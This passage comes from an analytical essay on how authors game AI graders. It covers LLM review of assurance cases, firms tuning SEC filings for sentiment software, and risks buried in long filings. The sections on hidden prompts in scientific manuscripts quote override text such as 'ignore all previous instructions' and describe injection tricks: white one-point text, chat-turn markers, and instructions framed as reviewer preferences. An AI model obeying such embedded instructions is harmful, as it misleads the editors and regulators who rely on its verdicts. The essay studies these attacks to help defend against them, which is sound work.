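Mamirov and colleagues recognise that providers may write their documents to score well, but they give three reasons to think the risk is limited. First, the framework demands detail, though this helps only if a brief mention scores lower than a detailed account. Second, three models vote on the scores, but models can share a bias, as GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini did when both overscored the AI Act excerpts. Third, they expect comparison with other providers and with earlier versions to expose inflated scores. This should help catch a single outlier, but it will work less well if every provider adds the same paragraphs.

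Authors can also use the Atlas to practise for grading. Its dashboard shows providers which subsections their documents are missing, which is one of its stated purposes. Grading costs about six cents per model, so a provider that built its own copy of the pipeline could grade a hundred drafts for about $6.

The choice of rubric can matter more than any of this. The Atlas's weighted percentages for xAI's Grok 3 add up to 75.5 points, but xAI scored 14 on the Stanford index, which assessed the same model. The Atlas gives Grok 3 full marks on critical risk, while Stanford gave it nothing in its own category for risks. The two rubrics have different requirements. Stanford's indicators include the names of outside evaluators and the code needed to repeat the tests. Its team also worked from company sources in 2025, whereas the Atlas searches more widely and has more recent figures. Both scores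 could be right, but a developer that can choose which one to show a customer or regulator can easily make itself look better.

### How models review assurance cases

An assurance case contains an argument, so a reviewer must do more than check that it covers a topic. It can also be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The paper tested whether language models could review cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way of drawing such arguments.

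GSN arranges an argument as a tree. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other elements record context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed.

The credit-scoring provider's top goal might be that loan officers can oversee the software. Its strategy could be to address each ability listed in Article 14 in turn. One subgoal would be that officers can override a score, with a test report on the override button as the solution. Every branch could end in similar evidence, and none of it would show that forty seconds is long enough for an officer to decide sensibly whether to override a score.

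The GSN standard has four review criteria, in increasing order of difficulty:

- *Argument comprehension*: can the reviewer trace each claim to its evidence?
- *Well-formedness*: is the structure free of errors such as circular arguments and unsupported claims?
- *Expressive sufficiency*: is the argument complete and unambiguous as written?
- *Argument criticism and defeat*: do the premises justify the conclusion, or can the reviewer find a "defeater", an objection that undermines it?

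The provider's case could do well on the first two and should fail the last.

Yu and colleagues turned each criterion into steps for the model to follow. The model had to name the flawed element, describe the problem and suggest a fix, all in a fixed notation. They compared a bare prompt, a prompt with these steps, and one that also included a worked example. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four cases, covering a car's lane-management system, Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that lets patients dose their own painkillers, and a messaging server. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews. The models also scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

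Average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models rarely agreed on individual scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, or about chance level. Yu and colleagues infer that the models interpret quality differently. That may be so, but there were only four cases, and kappa tends to be lower anyway when scores cluster in the middle.

The study can't show how often a model would pass a bad case, because none of the cases had a reference verdict. Instead, one researcher rated the 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The steps and the worked example generally improved the ratings, and DeepSeek-R1 did best overall.

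All four models made mistakes about the structure of the argument. They missed some undeveloped goals and duplicate labels, and occasionally cited elements that did not exist. In the pump case, two goals had the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although one had it. The models also objected to supporting documents cited in the cases simply because they had not been given them.

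### A tidy argument with weak evidence

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with labels. A harder problem is that the grader sees only a reference to the evidence, which a better model doesn't solve. In the Baidu case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that two goals relied on the same operational testing logs and that the argument would fail if the logs did not cover both. The objection was good, but it had to be conditional because the model could not open the logs, as a human reviewer could. An author could remove the objection by writing that the logs cover both goals, or by citing two documents with separate labels.

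The reviews can help an author do this. When DeepSeek-R1 found that the pump's assurance case offered no support for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses, it suggested adding test results, hazard analyses or clinical data. An honest engineer would get that evidence, but someone who only wanted a better review could add a solution with a suitable title without getting the evidence, and the two assurance cases might look much the same on the page.

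Models also seem to help more with form than with substance. When given the steps and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reviews with an average usefulness score of 1.9 on well-formedness and 2.8 to 3.0 on the other criteria (1 is best). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but Gemini did not. An author who used such a reviewer to prepare a submission would probably fix the structure first, and weak evidence might remain after every round of review.

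Real cases are also much bigger than the ones in this study, which had between 24 and 76 elements. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on two industrial cases: a 317-element case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-element case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. An earlier project used AI to generate 171 objections to these cases, which people then reviewed by hand. The 2026 paper automates that review. Experts would have less to read if software discarded the poor objections, but a case's author would benefit whenever it discarded a good one.

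The template used by Yu and colleagues places the whole assurance case in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions. Developers train models to prioritize those instructions, so a command hidden in the case might carry more weight there than in a user message. The study did not test for prompt injection. Moving the case to the user message would be easy and would at least remove any extra weight a hidden command gets from the system prompt.

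## Annual reports rewritten for machine readers

Companies listed in the United States have had machine readers for much longer than AI developers have. They file annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Hedge funds and banks use software to download the filings, estimate how positive or negative they sound, and help decide what to buy or sell. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies write differently as a result. The final version appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023, and the June 2022 draft gives the detailed results. These filings are the best-documented case of regulated parties adapting documents to software, although most of that software was far simpler than today's language models.

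### Counting the machine readers

Outsiders can't see whether a fund's software has scored a particular filing, so Cao and colleagues counted machine downloads instead, using the SEC's public server logs from 2003 to mid-2017. They classified an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day or if the logs identified it as a web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders among institutional investors were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

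The team estimated each new filing's machine readership from the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale. A download shows only that a program fetched the file, so the count is an upper bound on machine reading.

Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could parse more easily, for example with properly tagged tables and fewer references to outside exhibits. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads (roughly six times as many) was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in a machine-readability score. Human downloads made no measurable difference. This kind of writing for machines is harmless and often useful.

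### A new list of negative words

Simple software measures a filing's tone by counting the words that appear on a list. Researchers long used the negative words in the Harvard General Inquirer, a general psychological dictionary designed with human readers in mind. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald reported that almost three-quarters of those words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. They published their own list, which became the leading one for software in research and industry. They also foresaw that companies might respond to such measurement by avoiding negative language.

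A company that wanted a better score could use the new list to see which words to avoid. The list's publication also gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have cut words on the new list after 2011 but not words on the Harvard list. If they were trying to sound more cheerful to everyone, they should have cut words on both lists.

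The team tested this on about 158,500 filings from 2004 to 2016, leaving out 2011, with a regression of this form:

N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls

N is the number of negative words per 100 words, and M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads. Post is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for filings up to 2010, so β₁ measures how much the link between machine readership and tone changed after the list came out. The controls include human downloads, company size and profitability.

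For the new list, β₁ was between −0.050 and −0.062. After 2011, having six times as many machine downloads was therefore associated with an extra drop of 9 to 11 negative words per 10,000, from an average of about 163. For the Harvard list, β₁ was between 0.010 and 0.029, so those words did not become rarer, and in one version of the test they became significantly more common. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers were replacing words on the new list with synonyms on the Harvard list.

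The effect is small for any single filing. Much of the variation in machine downloads comes from growth over the years, so downloads for two companies in the same year would usually differ by less than a factor of six. But these are averages over thousands of companies, some of which may have made no effort to adapt while others did much more.

Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words about litigation, words about uncertainty, weak modal words such as "could", and strong modal words such as "must". After 2011, all four kinds became rarer in filings with many expected machine readers. Readers use words like "could" and "approximate" to judge how sure the author is, so losing them from a compliance document might do more harm than losing gloomy words.

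### Other explanations for the change in tone

The economy was recovering from the financial crisis, so companies may have had less bad news to report. The regression removes changes that affected all companies equally, but the recovery could have helped companies with many machine readers more than others. Adding controls for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives barely changed the estimate. But none of those controls covers an ordinary restructuring, and "restructuring" fell more per filing than any other word that was on the new list but not on Harvard's. That ranking compares all companies before and after 2011, so a fall in bad news could explain part of it.

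A long-running trend is a less likely explanation, because companies in the top and bottom thirds for machine downloads changed their tone in parallel until about 2011. After that, the companies with more machine downloads cut the newly listed words faster. Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009, so some companies could have reacted early. The regression counts 2009 and 2010 as "before", so any early reactions would make the measured effect too small.

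The possibility that companies were writing for people is harder to rule out, since human analysts also dislike the word "misstatement". The regression lets the effect of machine downloads change after 2011, but not the effect of human downloads or company size, so it doesn't account for the possibility that large, closely watched companies might have become more careful with such words for the sake of human investors. The Harvard comparison only partly addresses this, because the Harvard list contains many words that an investor wouldn't mind.

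The direct evidence of intent is anecdotal. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also mention reports that investor-relations departments test drafts on algorithms before publishing them, much as an audited party could practise on a private grader. Adaptation to software seems to best explain the timing and pattern of the change, but its size is uncertain.

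Word counts also can't show whether companies reworded facts or left them out. The count would fall whether a company called a restatement a "revision" or stopped mentioning an inquiry. The tone measured by the new list did become worse at predicting stock returns after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to manage it, but published trading signals often weaken anyway.

### From word lists to BERT

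A company can avoid the words on a list with little more than search and replace. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is harder to game because it interprets words in the context of the sentence. But Google published the code and the model, so a company could run its drafts through BERT and see which sentences scored badly.

The SEC's logs stop before BERT's release, so Cao and colleagues needed other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. Another was the supply of information-technology graduates in the states where its shareholders had their headquarters. A company has little control over where its shareholders are based, so this second measure is less likely to reflect the company's own choices.

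The team then used FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, to count negative sentences in the section of the 10-K where managers discuss results. They compared filings from 2016 and 2017 with filings from 2019. On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped shareholders cut their share of negative sentences significantly more than other companies did.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from 2011 because it covers only one year after BERT's release and about 6,500 observations. The version of FinBERT the team used comes from a 2020 paper, so companies probably did not tune their 2019 filings to that exact model. If they did adapt to machine readers, they must have adapted to other tools, and the changes carried over to FinBERT. Still, the result suggests that replacing a word list with a model that reads whole sentences does not stop companies from adapting.

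### Who adapted most

Cao and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the choice a company faces. The company gains k for each unit by which its share price rises, and inflating its tone by an amount a costs it c × a², through lawsuits or lost reputation. The best amount of inflation is:

a* = kΣ₀ / [4c(Σ₀ + Σ_η)]

Σ₀ is the uncertainty about the company's value, and Σ_η is the noise from parsing the filing with software. In the model, a company inflates its tone more when it has more to gain from a high price, and less when doing so costs more. It also gains more from inflated tone when the filing is easy to parse, because traders' software reacts more strongly to a clear signal. The model assumes that the software does not fully correct for inflated tone.

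The data broadly fit these predictions. For the difference between the two word counts, β₁ was −0.102 among the quarter of companies with the greatest need for outside finance and −0.075 among the rest, though this gap could be chance (one-tailed p = 0.071). A company about to sell shares or borrow gains more from impressing investors. β₁ was −0.054 among the quarter with the highest litigation risk and −0.090 among the rest (p = 0.027), perhaps because shareholders who sue can use rosy wording as evidence.

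A provider that can't sell its product without a pass has much to gain from a better grade, so k would be large. Penalties for misleading documents would raise c.

### Disclosures that a model finds but does not use

*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites research showing that retail investors now ask language models about companies at scale, and that trading activity is associated with the answers. Liu and Liu tested whether a risk that a model can find in a filing also affects the model's judgment. Their August 2026 draft is marked "very preliminary".

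They took the annual reports of 12 US companies and wrote one paragraph for each that disclosed a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length. The effect of the disclosure is the model's judgment with the risk paragraph, minus its average judgment with the neutral ones:

Use(ℓ) = Decision(T, ℓ) − average of Decision(N₁, ℓ) to Decision(N₅, ℓ)

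T is the version with the risk, N₁ to N₅ are the neutral versions, and ℓ is the length of the text. Liu and Liu increased the length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company, so a sensible reader would have no reason to change their judgment. In a separate request, they asked the model directly what information the filing contained about the risk.

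| Model | Judgment | Effect at 2,000 tokens (percentage points) | Effect at 128,000 tokens (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B (base) | Probability of "sell" | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of "sell" | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Probability of "sell" | +10.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | Stated probability of default | +6.1 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Recommendation | +16.5 | +2.9 |

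At full length, the smaller Qwen model responded to the risk no more than to an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when asked directly, it reported the risk correctly for all 12 companies at every length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, also became worse at finding the risk and found it for 7 of the 12 companies at full length.

The result for Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, is less clear. The disclosure's effect at full length was above zero but within the range that irrelevant paragraphs produced, and the drop from the short text could be due to chance. The effect generally persisted in longer texts for larger models. Liu and Liu did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better.

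They also made seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In the short text, the smaller Qwen model's probability of "sell" differed by 23 points between the mildest and worst versions. In the long text, it differed by only 4 points, although the model still correctly picked the worse of two versions 79% of the time.

Because invented paragraphs might give unusual results, Liu and Liu also removed real disclosures from 20 actual filings. When Qwen3.5 27B was given a short excerpt, removing one of the 16 clearly adverse disclosures changed its judgment by 4.2 points. When it was given the complete filing, removing a disclosure had an average effect of zero, although the model could retrieve all 20. The smaller Qwen model did not respond to the real disclosures even in short excerpts, so this evidence comes from one model.

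### Burying a weakness in a long document

Liu and Liu did not test whether authors could exploit this gap, but anyone who has to disclose a weakness could try by stating it plainly, once, in a very long file. The disclosure is then on record, and a check for that specific weakness will find it, but a model that gives an overall verdict may still give it almost no weight. The author needs no hidden text, false statement or euphemism, and can easily defend a long file as thorough. Annual reports have been getting longer anyway. Cao and colleagues cite research that found 10-Ks became five times as long between 2005 and 2017.

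The credit-scoring provider from the earlier example could therefore state its forty-second limit plainly and add a few hundred pages of accurate detail about everything else. This might work better than moving the limit to the back of the file. When Liu and Liu kept the length of the text fixed and moved the risk paragraph from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question, its effect did not change. When they kept that distance fixed and lengthened the text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the effect fell by 0.8 points.

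The kind of padding may matter too. Surrounding the risk with other companies' risk disclosures weakened its effect on Qwen3.8-max more than unrelated text did, though not on the smaller Qwen model. A provider might therefore hide a major limitation better by listing dozens of minor ones than by adding pages of technical description.

How well this works depends on how the operator runs the grader. AIReg-Bench's short excerpts leave little room for padding. A pipeline that summarises a long file in pieces and grades the summaries would be much easier to exploit. When Liu and Liu built one that limited the length of its summaries, the�summaries left out the risk in all 24 tests on short texts and in 21 of 24 on long ones. The model had filled them with routine facts from the start of each piece, such as revenue and expenses. An author could exploit this by opening every section with routine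 facts.

Asking the smaller Qwen model what the filing said about the risk, then putting its answer next to the request for a judgment, raised the effect from 0.4 to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens and from about zero to 4.3 points in complete filings. The model still had the full text available, and all 12 companies showed the effect at 128,000 tokens. Repeating the risk paragraph word for word just before the question did little for the same model. Extended reasoning did not restore the effect on Qwen3.8-max at full length, and at 2,000 tokens it reduced the effect from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9.

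This remedy requires the operator to know which weakness to ask about. An operator grading human oversight would probably ask whether staff can override a score, but might not ask how long the software keeps each case open.

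## Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

Some scientists have hidden instructions to language models in papers they submitted for peer review. This is more direct than burying a weakness in a long filing, because it tries to change what the grader is told to do. Many reviewers now get help from a language model, with or without permission. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had AI assistance. At that rate, a paper with three independent reviewers would have about a 40% chance of at least one such review.

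Peer review resembles compliance grading in that an author with a stake in the outcome writes a document that a model helps judge. The main difference is that reviewers often use models unofficially, with whatever prompt and software are at hand, while a regulator can choose its setup and test it.

### Eighteen preprints

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. The 17 preprints came from 14 institutions, according to Jones (2026) in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*. All were on arXiv, the largest preprint server. According to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*, most were in computer science, and the research teams came from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, among other countries. The authors hid the instructions by using white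 or tiny letters.

Lin searched for similar phrases on 7 July 2025 and found them in 18 papers. Ten contained an instruction to give a positive review, and two of those also contained an instruction not to highlight anything negative. Three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance for the paper's "exceptional novelty" and other virtues, and two combined this with the instruction to give a positive review. The last three contained an outline for the whole review, with four major strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to admit, such as the formatting of figures. The influence of such an outline could be harder to notice, since a review without any criticism might make the person who requested it suspicious.

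Much of the wording was identical across papers, which suggests to Lin that authors copied it from one another. Searches of four other preprint servers found no cases, and a Google Scholar search found none in published papers.

The count is a minimum because a keyword search finds only the phrases the searcher thinks of. Authors can also put an instruction in the confidential version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper, so the public cases may mostly be those in which someone forgot to remove the instruction.

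Some authors conceded that the practice was "inappropriate", and one planned to withdraw the paper. Others defended it as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who leave their work to AI.

### A retracted paper

In October 2026 the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones reports that its text included a hidden prompt with commands to ignore all previous instructions, write a positive review immediately and avoid negative aspects. Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed out the prompt on LinkedIn.

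Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after finding that it breached editorial policies. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript, in white one-point letters in the data-availability statement. Few people read these statements closely, and compliance documents are full of similarly routine passages.

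Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) also describes a hidden instruction in a preprint on another server, SSRN. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in published research, found it by searching for typical phrases. The authors had placed a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the colour of the graph, with a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The journal version does not contain the box.

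Outsiders like Brown can examine only the versions that authors make public, but a regulator holds the file its grader read and can search it for hidden text years later.

### Prompts that failed and prompts that worked

Finding a hidden prompt in a paper doesn't show that it influenced a review. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested one of the prompts from the preprints by adding it in white text to two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to list each paper's strengths and weaknesses and rate it out of 10, five times with the prompt and five times without. The average ratings were 8.3 and 8.0 for the original papers. With the prompt, they were 8.7 and 8.0, and every review still listed weaknesses.

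In a larger test with four differently worded review requests, five prompts from the preprints had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. The model didn't follow the hidden instructions, but it had received them, because it confirmed when asked that the paper contained an instruction.

The team then wrote its own prompts, which worked much better. These were worded as a further preference of the reviewer rather than as an order to ignore the model's instructions, so they did not contradict the request for a review. They also began with a marker like those chat software uses to open the user's turn, which may lead a model to treat what follows as part of the user's request. On 26 rejected papers, the more effective of two such prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79.

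The marker seems to matter a great deal. Collu and colleagues removed it from another hidden instruction, which told GPT-4o to use lookalike letters in its review. The share of reviews containing those letters fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on the other.

An injection can also work without a marker. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used two plain sentences that called the paper really good and asked for high scores. A hostile version called it really bad and asked for low ones. Keuper tested both versions, and a control without any injection, on 1,000 ICLR submissions from 2024 with ten models. The table gives the share of ratings that were "borderline accept" or better, and the share that were invalid because they were not on the conference's scale.

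| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Hostile injection | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
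| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Keuper placed the sentences directly before the paper in the user's message, which made the attacker's task easy. In the first test by Collu and colleagues, the prompt came at the end of the paper. Differences in position, wording and choice of models could each explain part of the difference in results.

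### Little room above a high score

Mistral Medium would have accepted 99% of the papers without the favourable injection, so the injection could add only one percentage point. The hostile injection cut the model's acceptance rate to zero, so the small gain is not evidence that it resists injection. The first test on GPT-4o also left little room for scores to rise, because the model already gave rejected papers about 8 out of 10. Only 43% of human reviewers' ratings of the submissions in Keuper's sample were favourable.

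An author gains most from a hidden instruction when the grader is strict. GPT-5 mini was the strictest of the models that returned only valid ratings, and the injection nearly doubled its acceptance rate. A regulator that replaces a lenient grader with a stricter one would get better verdicts on honest documents, but it would give dishonest authors more reason to try an injection.

Hidden instructions barely changed the ratings from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek in either direction. These models also gave more than half of their ratings in a form the operator had ruled out, such as a 4 on a scale that has no 4. Keuper speculates that a model is easier to manipulate if it follows instructions precisely. If so, the resistant models are of little use to an operator, because they would be poor graders.

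### GPT-5 and disguised instructions

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, ran a broader comparison of 13 models and 15 attack strategies. Some strategies disguised the command with misspellings or odd symbols. Others presented it as part of a harmless technical job, such as testing the software, or supported it with invented endorsements. The team hid each text in white one-point letters in the corner of the last page. The models scored papers out of 35 points across seven criteria, and 21 or more counted as acceptance.

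The effect varied widely by model. The 15 strategies raised the share of papers accepted by as much as 86 percentage points for Mistral Small and 82 for Gemma 3, but by at most 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None changed the share that GPT-5 accepted. Some strategies backfired. For example, claiming that experts had unanimously praised the paper lowered GPT-5's average score by about one point.

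These comparisons have weaknesses. The commercial models reviewed only 50 papers, compared with 200 for the open ones, so Gemini's 13 points correspond to about six papers. The acceptance rate of Tulu 3, an open model, rose by exactly 35.35 points under 11 of the 15 strategies. It may have accepted every paper that contained any unusual text, in which case the content of the instruction hardly mattered.

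GPT-5 mini appears in both studies. Keuper's two sentences raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100%, while none of the strategies used by Sahoo and colleagues changed it. File conversion probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same conversion delivered the hidden text to open models that did react. The position of the text may have mattered, and a capable model may recognise an elaborate disguise as an attack more easily than it would a sentence of praise. Sahoo and colleagues also wrote a system prompt intended to correct for bias, and their attacks had to raise a total of seven scores instead of one overall rating. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

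An operator who read only the December paper would have thought GPT-5 mini was safe. All these models are at least a year old, and a newer one might do better or worse. A result for a model holds only for the prompt and pipeline it was tested with, so a regulator would have to test its own setup.

### Text that never reaches the model

A hidden instruction can work only if the software that prepares the file passes it on to the language model. Keuper tested five ways of processing a paper. ChatGPT's website, a common PDF library and Mistral's document reader all extracted white and tiny text from a PDF. Google's Gemini website did not, and neither did Mistral's reader when it received an image of the page.

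Collu and colleagues got a different result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose response indicated that it could find a word from their hidden prompt. They inferred that the hidden text had reached the model, and one of their prompts did raise its average rating from 7.23 to 8.19. Google may have changed its software between the two tests, or it may process files differently depending on their length or layout. Authors who rely on hidden text can't be sure that it will reach the model from a reviewer's copy.

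Giving the model both the text and an image of each page seems to help, though not reliably. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hid manipulative text after the conclusion of 50 rejected papers and submitted them to four automated review systems. Their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, receives each PDF in both forms. It detected the text in 8 of the 50 papers and, in most of those, treated it as a severe ethical violation. The team found that the hidden text strongly influenced the reviews from all four systems.

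A scientist may accept a one-in-six chance of exposure, but a company that needs a regulator's goodwill for years has more to lose, particularly if the regulator can run better detectors on old files.

### Average scores can hide the damage

Teo and colleagues measured the effect both by recording the score each system gave and by having GPT-4.1 infer a score out of 10 from the written review.

| Review system | Change in its own score | Change in the score GPT-4.1 inferred |
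|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| AgentReview | +0.43 | +1.68 |
| AI Reviewer | +1.32 | +0.72 |
| LLM-Review | gives no score | +2.42 |

The average change in the first row is near zero, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points for the system's own score. Papers in which the system caught the manipulation probably lost many points, which would offset gains for the others. The manipulation could therefore have raised most papers' scores even though the average barely changed.

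AgentReview's scores hardly moved because its procedure gives nearly every paper between 4 and 6, but its written reviews became much more favourable. A stable score therefore offers little protection against manipulation if a human official reads the grader's explanation before deciding.

The AI Reviewer shows the opposite pattern. Teo and colleagues suggest that its text changed less because a second model, which never received the hidden instruction, combined the individual reviews. The system also fills in a limitations section, which the hidden text did not mention. Both features are easy to copy in a compliance grader.

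### Papers with a known flaw

Most of these experiments used papers that a conference had rejected. A favorable review of such a paper is only weak evidence of a false pass, because the paper may be sound and reviewers often disagree. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, comes closer to testing for false passes because its flaws were planted deliberately. It used four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and three with a distinct flaw in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version 30 times under each condition, with either a neutral prompt or a strict one.

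According to Tomorrow's Publisher, hidden praise and instructions raised the quality scores on all three models. In some conditions, the models went from never recommending acceptance to nearly always recommending it. They also became worse at identifying the paper's flaws, and strict prompts did not consistently prevent the effect. The models were small even for the time, and all of them read variants of a single paper. Still, missed flaws are more worrying than higher scores, because a regulator would want the grader to find the forty-second limit in the credit-scoring provider's file whatever score it gave.

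In an informal test, Lin found that hidden prompts did not change a model's output when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. This fits with Collu and colleagues' finding that the prompts in circulation were weak. The medical experiment suggests that demanding rigour will not be enough to stop a stronger prompt.

### The trap defence

The claim that the prompts were traps for rule-breaking reviewers is somewhat plausible. Many venues forbid reviewers to use AI, and authors who suspect a reviewer of using it have few ways to prove it. Collu and colleagues treat prompts meant to detect AI use as a separate category, and they tested prompts for this purpose.

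Lin argues that the prompts' wording doesn't fit the defence that they were traps, because all 18 asked for something that would benefit the author. A real trap would contain a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as one to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author.

The hidden prompts would also have made poor traps for reviewers who used language models. A trap has to leave a sign that the author can recognise, and a favourable review isn't one, because models tend to be favourable anyway. Prompts that supplied whole phrases of praise might have left a clearer sign, but an author who recognised those phrases would have had to report a reviewer who had just recommended the paper. The SSRN prompt is even harder to defend as a trap, because requesting a "balanced" review makes the result look more ordinary.

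None of this proves that every author intended to cheat. Those who copied a popular phrase may not have thought much about it, and Lin avoids attributing malice to them. But the wording shows that if the prompts had worked, authors would have benefited from keeping quiet, which makes the prompts poor traps.

### Hidden text as a detector

Lin proposes that journals use the same technique by adding a harmless hidden instruction to the copy that goes to reviewers. Any model that follows it will replace certain letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". A person sees no difference, but a simple search of the submitted review finds the foreign letters.

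Collu and colleagues tested instructions of this kind from the author's side. GPT-4o used the lookalike letters in 78% of its reviews, and the rate ranged from 58% to 93% depending on how the reviewer worded the request. In reviews of two papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the letters 63% of the time, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used them every time. The letters reach the final review only if the reviewer pastes the model's text.

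A second instruction told the model to mention an unrelated mathematical theorem. A reviewer who hadn't read the paper might repeat the theorem even when writing the review in their own words. GPT-4o complied in only 35% of reviews, and the rate depended heavily on the paper's subject. It was 80% for a theoretical paper in which the theorem looked plausible and 3% for one with little theory. The two instructions together worked 95% of the time.

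Neither sign appeared in reviews of unaltered papers. This is an advantage over software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text. Collu and colleagues cite false-positive rates above 20% for one such detector. The hidden instruction also distinguishes reviewers who uploaded the paper to a model from those who wrote a review and had a model polish the language, which some venues allow.

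A review without the telltale sign may still have come from a model, however, because the reviewer may have used a resistant one or noticed the hidden instruction. The method also works only while models follow instructions hidden in documents, a weakness that editors want fixed because authors can use it to manipulate reviews. If developers train models to disregard such text, editors will lose this way of detecting model use. For now, an agency that promises human assessment could use the method to check whether its assessors paste files into a chatbot, but it would not be useful where a model is the official grader.

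### Rules and penalties

Rules on reviewers' use of AI came first, and they differ widely. Lin found in July 2025 that Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned it, 32% permitted it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Collu and colleagues note that NeurIPS and CVPR, two large AI conferences, forbade reviewers in 2025 from entering papers into any language model.

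Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no scores, and people make the final decision. A hidden instruction therefore can't raise an AI score, though it could still influence the review that people read.

Explicit rules for authors are newer. Keuper notes that ICLR's 2026 rules forbid manipulative prompt injections. Guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). The Taylor & Francis retraction shows that a publisher can also act under its general editorial policies.

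Penalties beyond rejection or retraction are less certain. US research agencies define misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and a hidden prompt does not clearly fall under any of them. Lin thinks institutions may judge a case more severely if the deception is demonstrable and materially affected the editorial decision. That effect would be hard to prove, because an editor may not know whether a reviewer used a model, or which one.

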